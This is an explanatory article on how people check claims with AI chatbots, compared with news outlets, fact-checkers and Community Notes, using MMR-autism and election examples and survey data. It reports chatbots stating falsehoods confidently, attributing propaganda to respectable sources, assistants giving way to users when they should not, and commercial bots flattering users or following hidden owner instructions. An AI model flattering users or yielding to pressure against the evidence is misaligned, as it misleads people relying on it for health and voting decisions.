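# How AI chatbots are changing the way people check claims about health, science and politics

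## How people check claims and how a chatbot produces a verdict

An AI assistant, or chatbot, is a program that answers questions in ordinary language. Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude, Perplexity and Grok run on large language models, which are systems trained on a huge body of text to predict what comes next. Some people use chatbots to check claims by pasting in a headline, quotation or photograph and asking whether it is true. Such a question is a verification request, and the judgement given in response (true, false, mixed or none) is a verdict. Journalists, health agencies and volunteers on social media also give verdicts, and did so long before chatbots. Researchers disagree about whether checking claims with chatbots leaves people better informed than using these older sources.

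The false claim that research has proved that the measles, mumps and rubella (MMR) vaccine causes autism serves as an example throughout. *A CDC Website Change May Contribute to the Public’s Uncertainty* (2025), from the American health policy research organisation KFF, reports that 63% of US adults had heard this claim by April 2025, but fewer than 5% called it "definitely true". Most chose "probably true" or "probably false", so many people have a reason to look it up.

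### The older routes

The Reuters Institute's *How the public checks information it thinks might be wrong* reports where people in many countries said they would go to check suspicious news online. They most often named a news outlet they trust, an official source such as a government website, or a search engine. Fact-checking sites also came up often, considering how few people read them routinely.

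At a news outlet, reporters and editors judge claims, and they can do it quickly when the story is already in the news. In November 2025 the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) rewrote its web page on vaccines and autism. CIDRAP News' *After unprecedented autism-vaccine messaging change, scientists, advocates say CDC no longer trustworthy* appeared the next day with doctors' objections. CBS News called the claim false in its headline, *CDC website is changed to include false claim about autism and vaccines*. But newsrooms only check claims that someone there thinks are worth covering.

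Many American parents who checked official sources would also have ended up on that CDC page. Until the change, it stated that studies had found no link between vaccines and autism. According to the new text, it is "not an evidence-based claim" to say that vaccines don't cause autism, since research hasn't excluded the possibility. CDC officials told CBS News that political appointees had made the change without input from the relevant staff. Funk (2026) reported in July, in *Cassidy Says He’ll Support CDC Nominee After Changes to Agency’s Autism Statement*, that the agency had altered the page again that year but kept that judgement. Brown (2026) reports in *Pediatricians and Health Departments Sidestep Trump’s CDC on Vaccine Guidance* that many pediatricians now say they can no longer send families there.

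Meanwhile, UN News' *WHO expert group reaffirms no link between vaccines and autism* (2025) reports that a World Health Organization (WHO) committee reviewed 31 studies published between 2010 and August 2025 and again found no causal link between vaccines and autism. An official page takes a minute to read and rests on years of research, but the reader cannot easily see whether scientists or politicians decided the final text.

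An ordinary search engine ranks pages and leaves the reader to judge the claim. The Reuters Institute found that people who search to check a claim mostly look for official sources in the results, while 26% look for traditional news outlets and similar shares look for fact-checkers, Wikipedia or specialist sites. This takes minutes, but a parent who finds both the CDC and the WHO in the results has to decide which to believe if they disagree.

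Professional fact-checkers publish reasoned verdicts on individual claims. At PolitiFact Georgia, reporters contact the speaker, consult experts and other sources, write the story and recommend a rating, which a panel of editors then debates (The Atlanta Journal-Constitution, *How does PolitiFact Georgia’s Truth-O-Meter work?*). The research alone can take hours, days or longer. In June 2026, the Duke Reporters' Lab counted 437 active fact-checking projects in 116 countries (Ryan, 2026, *2026 census*), a small number for the amount of material online.

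In *Political Fact-Checking Efforts are Constrained by Deficiencies in Coverage, Speed, and Reach*, Wack, Duskin and Hodel (2024) searched for fact-checks of 135 false, misleading or unsupported rumours about the 2022 US midterm elections and found them for 63 (47%). The median check came four days after the rumour surfaced, and on average 79% of the posts spreading a rumour had gone out by then. This problem mostly affects new claims. Fact-checkers dealt with an old claim like the one about MMR years ago, and anyone can find their work in seconds.

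Community Notes, the system on X (formerly Twitter), relies on volunteers to check claims. *Timeliness, Consensus, and Composition of the Crowd* (Razuvayevskaya, Tayebi and colleagues, 2025) describes how it works. A contributor needs a six-month history on the platform and a verified phone number, and has to rate other people's notes before writing any. Suppose someone posts the MMR claim and a contributor writes a note that marks the post as potentially misleading and links to the WHO review. The note starts with the status "needs more ratings", and X will not consider displaying it until at least five people have rated it.

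X's algorithm displays a note only if raters who tend to disagree with each other find it helpful, so a simple majority is not enough. It infers who tends to disagree from how they have voted on other notes, not from any stated party or ideology. A note's status can change for two weeks and then locks. X says its own staff cannot edit notes. *Needs More Ratings* (2026) reports that since July 2025 outsiders have also been able to run AI programs that write notes.

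Requiring agreement across camps makes it harder for one side to push a note through, but most notes never reach that agreement. In a dataset of 1.8 million notes, Razuvayevskaya and colleagues found that 11.5% reached agreement on publication, and that notes appeared an average of 65.7 hours after the post. Very late notes probably pull that average up. For health posts, *Better with Experience* (2026) reports a median of six to seven hours before anyone writes a note and about as long again before raters reach a verdict; about 10% of health notes are eventually rated "Helpful".

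Organised voting can also remove a note's "helpful" rating. Columbia Journalism Review describes a note that earned the rating in about three hours and lost it about a day later, after the account behind the post had asked more than 160,000 Telegram subscribers to vote the note down.

*Professional and community-based fact-checking show different strengths* (Brandtzaeg, Alvestad and colleagues, 2026) reviews 21 studies of the two systems. People generally trust professional checks more, but volunteers work faster and cover more. Neither system does well on trust, scale and effect at once.

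The main advantage of assistants is speed. *Fact-check?* (Wack and Warren, 2026) found that Grok, the assistant on X, took a median of 59 seconds to reply to public verification requests. Among the questioned posts that had a displayed note when the researchers collected their data, the note had appeared a median of 7.3 hours after the first request to Grok.

### From "is this true?" to a verdict

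A lot happens in that minute, and each step can go wrong in its own way.

A chatbot has to work out which claim it is being asked to check. In a social media thread, the question is often just "Is this true?", so the chatbot has to find the claim in the post above, which may contain two assertions, a joke and a cropped photograph. In a private chat, users phrase the claim themselves, and small differences in wording matter. "Has research proved that MMR causes autism?" and "Have studies ruled out every possible link?" can have different correct answers. Someone who asks the second question but is worried about the first may be misled by a reply in which every sentence is true.

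The model then draws on what it retains from training. Training adjusts billions of numerical settings until the model predicts text well, but it does not store a library of documents to consult. The model retains facts best when they recur across many texts. This helps with the MMR question, because decades of articles refute the claim. Training works badly for an obscure local rumour or the exact wording of a quotation, where the model can produce a fluent guess. It also can't cover events after the training data ends. Without a search, a model whose data stops in mid-2025 would describe the CDC's page as denying any link, which was correct until November 2025.

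Retrieval is meant to fix this. The assistant turns the question into one or more search queries, receives a list of pages, and adds passages from some of them to the text the model works from. It sometimes skips a search it needs. Sometimes the query repeats the claim's wording and returns pages that share its premise. A useful page may be behind a paywall, and the only online material about an hour-old claim may be posts repeating it. According to *Asking Grok* (Bobek, Demirel and Pröllochs, 2026), Grok also draws on live discussion on X. This helps with breaking news but also brings in the rumours that users want to check.

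The chatbot must then weigh the evidence, usually without a separate component for doing so. The model processes the question, the retrieved passages and the developer's instructions together, and generates text that fits them all in a style that earlier training rewarded. How it weighs the sources can change the verdict, as the two official pages on vaccines show. A model whose training has made it favour US government sites may answer "not ruled out", while one that gives more weight to the research itself will answer "no". The model can also treat ten websites that copied one press release as ten independent sources. Newer assistants often work through intermediate steps and search again when pages conflict, which should catch some of these mistakes but not all.

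Finally, the assistant writes a single answer. A page of search results can show that sources disagree, but a single paragraph can hide the disagreement or hedge so much that it calls a plainly false claim "mixed". Citations help only if the reader opens them and the cited page supports the sentence. Many answers give the reader nothing to open. Wack and Warren found that 30.4% of Grok's replies named a source or gave a link, 59.8% referred vaguely to reports or searches, and the rest gave a verdict without referring to any source. Models also usually choose their words with some randomness, so two people who ask the same question can get different wordings and occasionally different verdicts.

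It also matters where the answer appears. In a private chat, only the user sees it. The user can ask which study it rests on or argue with it, and some assistants give way when they should not. An AI search summary, such as Google's AI Overviews, sits above ordinary search results and reaches people who typed in a few words and may not have wanted a verdict. When someone tags a bot such as Grok under a post, it replies in public, where the post's author and other readers can see the answer. Bobek and colleagues found that few people see these replies in practice. Unlike a Community Note, a bot's reply is posted without people first agreeing on it. People can also tag the bot to score a point in an argument.

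### Discernment and wrong rejection

To compare these routes, researchers need a measure of how well people tell true from false. The usual one is discernment:

discernment = average belief in true claims − average belief in false claims

Suppose people rate how strongly they believe a set of claims, from 0 to 100. Before they use a checker, they rate the true claims 60 on average and the false ones 40. Discernment, the difference between the two averages, is 20. Afterwards the averages are 65 and 30, so discernment is 35. Of the 15 points gained, 5 come from believing the true claims more and 10 from believing the false ones less.

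A second checker might make people doubt all claims equally. Belief in the false claims would again fall from 40 to 30, but belief in the true ones would also fall, from 60 to 50, so discernment would stay at 20. In a study that tested only false claims, the two checkers would get the same score, and the second would look like a success even though it only made people more suspicious.

Wack and Warren cite survey experiments by Hoes and colleagues (2024) in which fact-checks, media-literacy lessons and news coverage of misinformation lowered belief in false information but also made factual information seem less credible.

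Disbelieving something true is a wrong rejection. It is the opposite error to believing something false, and the same person can make both:

| | The claim is true: "Large studies have found no link between MMR and autism" | The claim is false: "Research has proved that MMR causes autism" |
|---|---|---|
| **The person believes it** | Correct belief | False belief |
| **The person disbelieves it** | Wrong rejection | Correct rejection |

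Older systems of correction deal mostly with false or misleading claims. Wack and Warren cite figures showing that only 11% of PolitiFact's articles and 29% of those at Snopes, another American fact-checking site, rate a claim true or mostly true. On X, a note that vouches for a post cannot appear under it, however many raters find it helpful, because of a filter that the two researchers found in the platform's published code. A chatbot has no such filter and answers questions about true and false claims alike, so it can reassure someone who doubts a true claim, but it can also wrongly persuade them that the claim is false.

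### What each kind of evidence can show

Surveys record what people say they do. They can cover whole countries and show differences by age or education, but people misremember what they did or exaggerate it to look good. The Reuters Institute warns that many people may overestimate how often and how thoroughly they check claims.

Logs record what people actually typed, but not whether they believed the answer. Wack and Warren used 47,899 requests to Grok, and Bobek and colleagues used 169,137 pairs of prompts and replies. An AI model that sorted the Grok requests classed about a quarter of them as rhetorical or as containing no question. The logs that outsiders can collect most easily are public, and people may well ask different things in private.

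To audit a chatbot's answers, researchers give it a fixed list of claims and compare its verdicts with a reference, often the verdicts of professional fact-checkers. The agreement rate is the share of claims on which the two verdicts match. This rate depends heavily on which claims are on the list, and it describes one version of a product that its maker may replace within months. It also doesn't measure what readers do with the answers.

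The effects of the answers are harder to measure, because people who ask chatbots differ from people who don't. In the Reuters Institute survey, for instance, adults under 35 were much more likely than older adults to say they would check with a chatbot. Suppose a survey finds that chatbot users have a discernment of 30 and everyone else has 20. If the users were already at 30 before they first used a chatbot, the gap is a selection effect, meaning that chatbot use did not cause it.

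Randomised experiments avoid this problem because chance decides who consults the assistant. With enough participants, the groups start out alike on average, so a later difference in belief comes from the assistant. But these experiments are somewhat artificial, because researchers pick the claims, often measure belief only minutes afterwards, and give the assistant to people who might never have thought to ask it.

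## Three views of what AI checking does to public knowledge

Researchers and fact-checkers have drawn three conclusions about AI checking. Several psychologists who study persuasion think it leaves the public better informed. Many fact-checkers think it does harm, or soon will. Other researchers, who mostly run surveys or analyse logs, see little change yet. Most hold their views with some reservations. David Rand, a Cornell University professor and one of the leading optimists, has co-written a paper that warns of the risks.

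### The case that it helps

The psychologist Thomas Costello helped create DebunkBot, a chatbot that argues with people about conspiracy theories they believe. In American University's *3 Minutes on Conspiracy Theories*, he repeats the common complaint that spreading a falsehood takes less effort than debunking it. He argues that AI can help reduce this imbalance because it responds immediately and spares people the mental work of refuting claims themselves.

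Speed matters most for claims that nobody else will check. Fact-checkers covered only about half of the midterm rumours described earlier, and a national election gets far more of their attention than most subjects. In November 2025, a post on X claimed that VVS Laxman was about to take over as coach of India's cricket team, and several users asked Grok whether this was true. Alt News, an Indian fact-checking site that is otherwise scathing about the bot, reports in *You know nothing, Grok* that it answered correctly. A journalist could have settled the question with a quick search, but no newsroom can do that for every small rumour on X.

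Assistants can also find evidence in languages the user doesn't read. Mike Caulfield, a digital literacy expert at the University of Washington, Bothell, told the American public broadcaster NPR about conspiracy theories that had been debunked only in Turkish. An AI tool found the Turkish material and summarised it for him (*We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda*, 2026). The same article cites research in which models described China's government more favourably in Chinese than in English, so people who ask in different languages may not get equally good answers.

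Fact-checkers have to guess why their readers believe a claim, while a chatbot can respond to the reasons a person gives. In an interview with The Wall Street Journal, Rand gave the example of the argument that the attacks of 11 September 2001 must have been an inside job because jet fuel doesn't burn hot enough to melt steel beams. The useful reply is that the steel didn't have to melt, because it loses about half its strength at the temperatures those fires reached. One person may believe that MMR causes autism because of a study they once read about, and another because a nephew's symptoms appeared soon after his vaccination. A general article on vaccine safety might not address either reason. Rand suspects that people who argue with believers often fail because the believers keep raising more evidence and few people have all the answers ready.

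Costello thinks the chatbot succeeds because it can "marshal lots of evidence and explain it well", and that it needs no special persuasion technique. He accepts that conspiracy theories also give people comfort and a sense of belonging, but he and his co-authors, Rand and Gordon Pennycook, think evidence can still change believers' minds. In Carnegie Mellon University's *DebunkBot Uses AI to Make Belief In Conspiracy Theories Crumble*, Costello is optimistic about people's "willingness to update their beliefs when shown good arguments".

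The optimists also expect chatbots to help with claims that are true but misleading. Costello thinks such stories had more impact during the pandemic than outright fabrications did. He gives the example of a *Chicago Tribune* headline about a "healthy" doctor who died two weeks after a COVID-19 vaccination. The doctor did die, though probably not because of the vaccine. Readers could err by dismissing the story as fake or by taking it as proof that the vaccine was dangerous. A chatbot can explain in one reply that the death was real but is weak evidence against the vaccine.

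AI checking may also have a social benefit. Correcting strangers in public often attracts abuse. In *Using Grok to Avoid Personal Attacks While Correcting Misinformation on X*, Caramancion (2026) suggests that people can avoid some of it by asking Grok to make the correction.

Researchers at the UK government's AI Security Institute make a more modest claim. In *Conversational AI increases political knowledge as effectively as self-directed internet search*, Luettgau, Kirk and colleagues (2025) compared chatbots with the internet search people already used, and concluded that a shift towards AI "may not lead to increased public belief in political misinformation". The institute is more positive in its own summary, where it writes that chatbots left people "better informed, not worse". The finding only partly supports the optimists, because chatbots matched search engines but didn't improve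 on them. It does answer critics who compare chatbots with an ideal source that nobody ever had. Morgan Wack, who studies political persuasion at the University of Zurich, similarly told NPR that traditional search tools were never perfectly useful or neutral.

The optimists concede that AI checking has limits and risks. Costello acknowledges a pessimistic forecast in which AI spreads falsehoods faster than it can stop them. He recommends asking ChatGPT about wild claims as "epistemic hygiene", a way to get another perspective without trusting the chatbot completely. Renault, Mosleh and Rand (2026), in *@Grok Is This True?*, call AI fact-checks on X "generally informative although far from perfect" and warn that they are becoming entangled with party politics.

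Rand's most important concession is that it is unclear how far a commercial assistant will correct people when it could flatter them. Researchers told DebunkBot to debunk, but a commercial assistant is also meant to produce responses that its user will like. Its owner might instruct it not to be fully accurate or neutral. The DebunkBot experiments therefore show what an assistant can do when its makers want it to correct people. They are weaker evidence of what happens when someone asks a commercial assistant a leading question.

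### The case that it harms

Critics worry that a fluent answer hides where its information came from. NPR ran its test with NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sites. One question was whether thousands of Ukrainian soldiers treated in French hospitals had stayed in France illegally. Meta AI attributed the claim to the French magazine *Le Point*, which had never reported it, though pro-Russian websites had spread a video that impersonated the magazine. Meta AI's warning that it could find no official confirmation came only in the sixth paragraph, so a reader who stopped earlier would have seen a false story attributed to a respectable source.

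Links don't always solve this problem. When NewsGuard asked Microsoft's Copilot how many Taiwanese had signed a petition to impeach their president, Copilot repeated a false figure and cited AmigoNews.net, part of a network of fake news sites reportedly controlled by the Chinese government. In NPR's test, ChatGPT handled a similar question well, pointing out that the numbers seemed to come from Chinese state media. This supports Caulfield's argument that chatbots can help people judge sources, but someone who asked only Copilot would not have seen the warning. *In Vilnius, fact-checkers double down on collaboration at GlobalFact 2026* (2026), from the European Fact-Checking Standards Network (EFCSN), describes how propagandists try to exploit this weakness by flooding the web with false content in the hope that AI models will repeat it.

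Errors are more dangerous when chatbots state them confidently. beSpacific's *Chatbots Spread Falsehoods 35% of the Time* reports that NewsGuard attributes a rise in errors between 2024 and 2025 to chatbots no longer declining questions about the news, a habit that was annoying but didn't mislead anyone. Full Fact's *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday* identifies less obvious failures. The British fact-checking charity found chatbots presenting outdated information as current and rules from one UK nation as if they applied in all four. Someone checking whether they are entitled to a benefit could easily be misled by an answer that is correct for a different part of the UK.

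People can then cite a chatbot's wrong verdict as evidence. AFP's *Hey chatbot, is this true?*, from June 2025, describes an AI-generated video of a giant anaconda in the Amazon. Grok called the video genuine and mentioned credible-sounding scientific expeditions, and many users then cited Grok as proof that the snake was real.

Full Fact concludes from its own tests that chatbots "cannot replace the role of fact checkers or human judgement in general". It accepts that some people may find them a useful starting point, and in its benchmark report it describes the overall picture as mixed, with accurate answers to many questions. OpenAI and Google dispute how well the charity's tests of false claims represent ordinary use. OpenAI objected that Full Fact had reached its models through a developer channel and given them links to posts instead of the images. Google said that the Gemini models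 were out of date and that its website consistently debunked the same claims when the company retried them. These objections are fair if the errors are taken as a measure of today's consumer apps, but they don't help users much, because users can't tell in advance which answers are wrong.

Angie Holan directs the International Fact-Checking Network, which supports fact-checkers worldwide, and her objection would apply even to an accurate assistant. She told AFP that assistants can give biased answers after people at the company change their instructions, and that she was especially concerned about Grok giving "pre-authorized answers" on sensitive matters. Official pages can also change under political pressure, but anyone could see the CDC's new wording on vaccines and autism. An assistant's instructions may be secret and its answers vary between users, so outsiders would find a deliberate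 change harder to spot. Full Fact therefore wants independent auditors and argues that AI companies shouldn't assess themselves. Rand also worries about hidden instructions, so the two camps differ here mainly in how much weight they give that concern.

The views differ more deeply over how much effort people put into judging claims themselves. In *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation*, Rani, Danry and colleagues (2025) at the MIT Media Lab accept that talking to an AI helps people judge individual items. But they suspect that the confident, tailored answers that make these conversations persuasive also encourage people to stop thinking for themselves. They cite earlier research in which people deferred to AI systems that were wrong, and in which explanations sometimes made this worse by making the output look more authoritative. In their own month-long study of 67 people, participants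 were worse at judging items without AI help by the end.

Costello and Rand see it as an advantage that the chatbot does the mental work. The MIT researchers think that people need to do some of that work to stay good at it. People scroll past far more claims than they will ever check and have to judge most of them unaided, so losing the skill could matter even if the assistant is reliable.

Fact-checkers also fear for the reporting that chatbots depend on. Holan said in a speech published by Poynter (2026), the American journalism institute that houses her network, that AI-generated summaries had undercut fact-checkers' business models. An assistant can answer a question using a fact-checker's article without the reader visiting the site, and a site with fewer readers earns less from advertising and donations. If the site closes, later assistants have less to draw on. Full Fact saw this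 dependence when several models corrected their mistakes only after it had published an article on the claim, and often cited that article. The Stanford Cyber Policy Center's *AI Chatbots Struggle at Fact-Checking, but Curated Evidence Can Help* recommends giving models a curated database of evidence.

The dependence is easier to establish than the financial damage. Jacobson (2026) reports in *At GlobalFact 2026, fact-checkers report challenges, resilience* that 30 fact-checking outlets closed in 2025 and only ten opened. He says a likely cause is that Meta, Facebook's owner, decided to end its American fact-checking programme. AI summaries may have made matters worse, but we can't tell by how much from the closures alone.

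Holan doesn't reject the technology. In the same speech, she quoted Pope Leo XIV's advice "neither to demonize nor idolize technological tools". The fact-checkers Jacobson heard at the conference were also enthusiastic about AI as an aid in their work. But they oppose the public using it in place of fact-checkers.

### The case that little has changed so far

Both arguments depend on AI checking being common enough to matter. The Reuters Institute's *Emerging uses of AI chatbots for news* (2026) gives reasons to doubt that it is. Only 1% of people in its international survey call chatbots their main source of news, and the report concludes that AI "currently plays a complementary role for most users". Use is also highest among people who already follow the news closely. If they ask a chatbot about MMR, they have probably seen the answer elsewhere, so the chatbot may neither correct a false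 belief nor introduce one.

Bobek and colleagues reach a similar conclusion about Grok. People on X mostly use it to find and check information, as they already did with other AI tools. The researchers call its adoption "widespread but shallow" because most users in their data asked only once. They see Grok as an early addition to Community Notes, since people usually ask it about a post before a helpful note appears, and posts that prompt more questions to Grok are no more or less likely to get a helpful note.

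Indicator's *Grok, is this true?* quotes a suggestion by Rand and his co-authors that bots like Grok "may be more of a substitute, rather than complement" for the notes volunteers write. It also describes a working paper by Yingxin Zhou and Jingbo Hou, who found that activity on Community Notes fell below its earlier trend in the three months after Grok's launch. This is compatible with the findings of Bobek and colleagues, who compared posts with one another and so would have missed a loss of interest in writing notes that affected every post. The fall doesn't prove that Grok was responsible, because other things on X may have changed in the same months.

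The researchers who see little change acknowledge limits in their evidence. Bobek and colleagues collected their data between March and May 2025, just after Grok arrived on X, and say they may have caught people trying out a novelty. They didn't test whether Grok's answers were accurate. They also worked from a sample of its replies, so some people who appear only once had probably asked it other questions.

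The Reuters Institute reports rapid growth and says that a third of those who use chatbots for news ask them how reliable a source is. Its questions are about news, and someone who asks ChatGPT whether a supplement damages the liver may not think of that as news. A small share of the public can also matter a great deal if those people consult chatbots on decisions about their health or their vote.

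This view is about the size of the effect so far, so it doesn't rule out either of the others. If use keeps growing, the dispute over whether AI checking helps or harms will matter more.

### The questions that divide them

The disagreement comes down to six questions, and the evidence on some is much better than on others.

1. **How widespread is the habit?** The case for little change depends on this most. Many surveys ask about AI use in general or about news, and both are broader than verification requests.

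2. **Which claims do people bring?** Optimists and critics have partly been studying different things. The AI Security Institute tested beliefs about immigration, climate change, criminal justice and vaccines, subjects on which reliable writing is plentiful. Most of the errors on Full Fact's list concern recent images and videos. Both could be right about the claims they studied, in which case the overall effect depends on what people actually ask.

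3. **How accurate are the answers, compared with fact-checkers and with search?** An assistant could be less reliable than a professional fact-checker and still better than the search results a person would otherwise have skimmed. Averages can mislead here too. Indicator's *Who gets Grokked the most* advises strongly against trusting Grok on a single fast-moving story, while accepting that its assessments may be "more right than wrong at scale".

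4. **What happens to people's beliefs?** The optimists need to show that discernment improves and that the improvement lasts.

5. **Whom do people trust, and who controls the verdict?** *The future of fact checking in the algorithmic society* raises the question of who decides what is true, and why anyone needs fact-checkers if AI systems can verify claims. An accurate verdict does little good if half the public rejects it because of who owns the chatbot, and a trusted one could do a lot of damage if its owner decided to change the answers.

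6. **Do people keep their own skill?** This depends on whether they open the sources and how well they judge a new claim when no assistant is helping. Someone could gain from every conversation with a chatbot and still get worse at this, so a study that stops when the conversation ends can't settle it.

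## How many people check claims with AI, and what they used before

In early 2025 the Reuters Institute asked about 97,000 people in 48 countries and territories where they would usually go if they wanted to check something important in the news online that they suspected was false, misleading or fake. People could choose as many answers as they liked. An AI chatbot was chosen by 9%, the lowest share for any of the nine places in the institute's ranking.

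| Where people would go | Everyone | Under 35 | 35 and over | Low education | High education |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A news source they trust | 38% | 36% | 39% | 29% | 46% |
| An official source, such as a government website | 35% | 37% | 34% | 25% | 43% |
| A search engine | 33% | 33% | 33% | 28% | 37% |
| A fact-checking website | 25% | 24% | 25% | 19% | 30% |
| Someone they know and trust | 19% | 19% | 20% | 18% | 21% |
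| Comments from other users | 18% | 22% | 17% | 17% | 19% |
| Wikipedia | 17% | 18% | 17% | 14% | 19% |
| Social media or a video network | 14% | 21% | 12% | 15% | 14% |
| An AI chatbot | 9% | 13% | 7% | 9% | 10% |

Another 13% didn't know where they would go.

Adults under 35 were almost twice as likely as older people to name a chatbot, but they named search engines, official sources and fact-checking sites about as often as older people did. They named more places overall, about 2.2 each compared with 2.0. Among the newer options, more young people would read other users' comments or look on social media than use a chatbot. *News trends for 2025* (Tobitt, 2025) quotes the institute's explanation that younger people lack a shared "hierarchy of validation", meaning an agreed ranking of sources.

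Education made a large difference to everything except the informal sources and chatbots. People with a lot of formal education were 17 points more likely than those with little to name a trusted news source, and 11 points more likely to name a fact-checking site. The gap for chatbots was one point. The chatbot share was small, at 9%, and less educated people were more likely to have no idea where to check, so the small gap is only weak evidence that chatbots might reach people whom newspapers and fact-checkers don't.

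The Reuters Institute also found that people on the right were less likely to name fact-checking sites, official sources or Wikipedia. The difference was larger for the fifth of respondents who couldn't place themselves on the left–right scale. Of these, 29% didn't know where they would check a claim, and the group as a whole was much less likely to name any of the leading sources. If some of them start asking chatbots, the chatbots may not be replacing an earlier habit of checking claims.

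All these figures describe what people think they would do if they decided to check a claim. Someone who checks twice a year counts the same as someone who checks every day. People also have a reason to exaggerate, because many see checking as important. In December 2025 the Pew Research Center, an American polling organisation, found that 65% of US adults thought it extremely or very important for people to "do their own research" on whether news is accurate.

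### Use of chatbots for news since 2025

The Reuters Institute's 2026 chapter on chatbots doesn't repeat the checking question, so it can't be used to tell whether the 9% has grown. The closest trend in the chapter is weekly use of chatbots for news, which rose from 7% to 10% in a year. Much of the growth came from parts of Asia, Africa and Latin America, and from southern and eastern Europe. Weekly use differs widely between countries. In 2025, the Reuters Institute found that it was 18% in its Indian sample and 3% in the UK.

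Chatbot use also varies with age. In 2026, 17% of the youngest group used chatbots for news each week, compared with 5% of the oldest. Enthusiasm for news matters about as much, with weekly use at 18% among the heaviest news consumers and 7% among people who get news once a day. People who see little change so far point out that only 1% of respondents called AI their main source.

The Reuters Institute also asked users in 45 markets how they use chatbots for news. The most common answer was asking a follow-up question (42%), ahead of getting the latest news (35%) and summarising it (34%). A third (33%) ask a chatbot to assess how reliable a news source is. These users are 10% of the public, so that third is about 3% of the public. This figure isn't comparable with the 9% who said a year earlier that they would check with a chatbot, because assessing a source's reliability is different from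 checking whether a particular claim is true.

Assessing sources ranks high among the uses of chatbots in Hong Kong and Turkey, where press freedom is poor, and in Hungary and Romania, where trust in news is low. People who doubt their own country's media may want an outside opinion. If so, demand for chatbots as checkers is highest where the local press gives them less reliable material to draw on. But the institute ranked the uses within each country, so a high rank doesn't mean that many people there use chatbots this way.

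People who use chatbots are also more likely to trust news from them. Among users, 44% do, compared with 17% of non-users. Across all respondents, 20% trust news from chatbots, while 37% trust most news most of the time. Using a chatbot may build trust, or people who already trust chatbots may be more likely to use them. More than half of users don't express trust in news from chatbots, so people evidently use these tools without believing everything they read there.

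Use of chatbots for news has grown similarly in the US, also from a low base. *The Share of Americans Who Get News From AI Chatbots* (Haner, 2026) reports a Pew survey from August 2026 in which 15% of US adults said they get news from chatbots at least sometimes, including 3% who said "often". The total was 9% in 2025. The share who never get news this way fell from 75% to 65% over the same period. Just 1% prefer chatbots to other ways of getting news. Among people who ever get news from chatbots, 57% say they come across inaccurate information at least sometimes.

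About half of US adults use chatbots, but most of those users rarely or never use them for anything they would call news. Pew's main report on chatbot use, *Americans and AI 2026* by Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, came out in June. It found that 49% of adults use chatbots and 60% read AI Overviews, according to *AI Chatbot Use Hits 49%, But Skepticism Stays High* (Southern, 2026). According to States United's *AI and Elections*, a third of adults used chatbots in 2024, and about a quarter now use them daily.

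Many more people come across AI answers without choosing to ask a chatbot. Eddy (2026), in *Americans Increasingly Say They See AI Summaries in Search Results*, reports that 59% of US adults now say they see these summaries often or extremely often, up from 45% in 2025. She notes that the summaries may have become more common, or people may have got better at noticing them.

Surveys measure this kind of exposure badly. In the 2025 Reuters Institute survey, only 2% of people said they had used Google's Gemini for news in the past week, even though that option included AI Overviews. The institute suspects that many readers don't realise AI wrote the summary at the top of their search results. Google has also held AI Overviews back from some news searches. In 2026, the Reuters Institute found that UK searches for the very latest news didn't bring one up, while searches for background to the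 news could. Someone looking up an old claim like the one about MMR is therefore more likely to get a summary than someone looking up an hour-old rumour.

Not all these people are checking claims with AI, since most searches are about other things, such as opening hours and recipes. But somebody who types "MMR autism" into Google and reads only the AI summary has used AI to check a claim, and may well tell a pollster that they used a search engine.

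### What voters ask before elections

Election polls sometimes ask directly about checking. *Conversational AI increases political knowledge as effectively as self-directed internet search* surveyed 2,499 eligible voters in the four days after the UK general election of July 2024, an early example that is now useful mainly as history. Of those who used chatbots, 32% had used one to look into current affairs or political issues before the election, which was 13% of all eligible voters.

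The researchers describe this as information relevant to people's vote, but the answer people picked, "UK current affairs or political issues", was broader. It would cover a question about how Parliament works as well as a request to check a claim. When the same survey asked where people had got political information in the previous four weeks, 9% named chatbots, compared with 54% for television, 36% for social media and 29% for internet search. The same group of people produced both 13% and 9%, depending on the question, so small differences between polls on this subject don't mean much.

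Two years later, chatbots were much better, but only 8% of US adults were using them for information about the midterms, according to *Few Americans Say They Are Asking AI Chatbots for 2026 Election Information* (Van Green, 2026). Pew surveyed 5,273 adults in mid-October, about three weeks before the vote. *Pew finds 8% of U.S. adults use AI chatbots for election information* (2026), from the local news site Fingerlakes1.com, adds that this group made up 15% of chatbot users and that adults under 50 were more likely to use chatbots this way than older adults (11% against 4%). That difference roughly matches the age gap in chatbot use generally.

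Of those people, 76% said they wanted candidates' positions, 71% wanted to check the accuracy of things they had heard or read elsewhere, and 40% wanted suggestions about how to choose whom to vote for. Since they made up 8% of US adults, just under 6% of adults were using a chatbot to check election claims. The breakdown is based on 427 people and has a margin of error of 5.7 points, which puts the share at roughly 5% to 6% of adults.

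In another American poll, Verasight's *Views on AI in elections* from March 2026, 24% of 1,000 adults said they use chatbots to fact-check something they saw online or heard from someone, four times Pew's figure. A difference in the questions helps explain the gap. Pew counted only people who had first said they were using chatbots for information about the 2026 elections, and someone who had asked ChatGPT about a rumour on immigration might not have thought that qualified. Verasight didn't limit the claims to elections or to a particular period.

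Other polls show that results depend heavily on the wording of the question. Anchor Change's *voters are using ai to fact check* describes a poll by the newsletter's author and the Rainey Center in which only 9% of voters said they had ever used AI to learn about politics or make a decision as a voter. In the Verasight poll, 56% said they never use chatbots to learn about politics, which leaves up to 44% who do. People probably remember more uses when a question lists them than when it asks about use in general. Caucus AI's *Who's Asking AI About the 2026 Election?* reports that in May, 15% of registered voters planned to seek political information from chatbots. That is nearly double the share Pew found in October, though Pew surveyed all adults and some people may have waited until the last weeks.

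The polls agree more closely on what people want from chatbots when they use them for politics. Checking claims was the second most common purpose in Pew's survey. In the Rainey Center poll, 43% of voters who had used or might use AI for political information named fact-checking, just behind summarising the news (44%). Verasight's figures imply that about half of the people who use chatbots for politics check claims with them.

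My best guess is that between a tenth and a quarter of American adults now check claims with a chatbot at least occasionally. Pew's 6% is too low for the total because it leaves out health, science and any political claims that people didn't connect with the midterms. Verasight's 24% may be a little high, because people readily agree that they fact-check things. Even 6% is about 15 million people. These polls don't show how often people do it.

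### Replacement or addition

The fact-checkers' fear of losing readers depends on AI replacing older ways of checking claims. People might use a chatbot instead of a search or a visit to PolitiFact, in addition to them, or to check a claim they would otherwise have scrolled past. These uses could have very different effects on what people believe. A quick answer could leave someone worse off if it replaces a careful fact-check, but better off if they wouldn't have checked at all.

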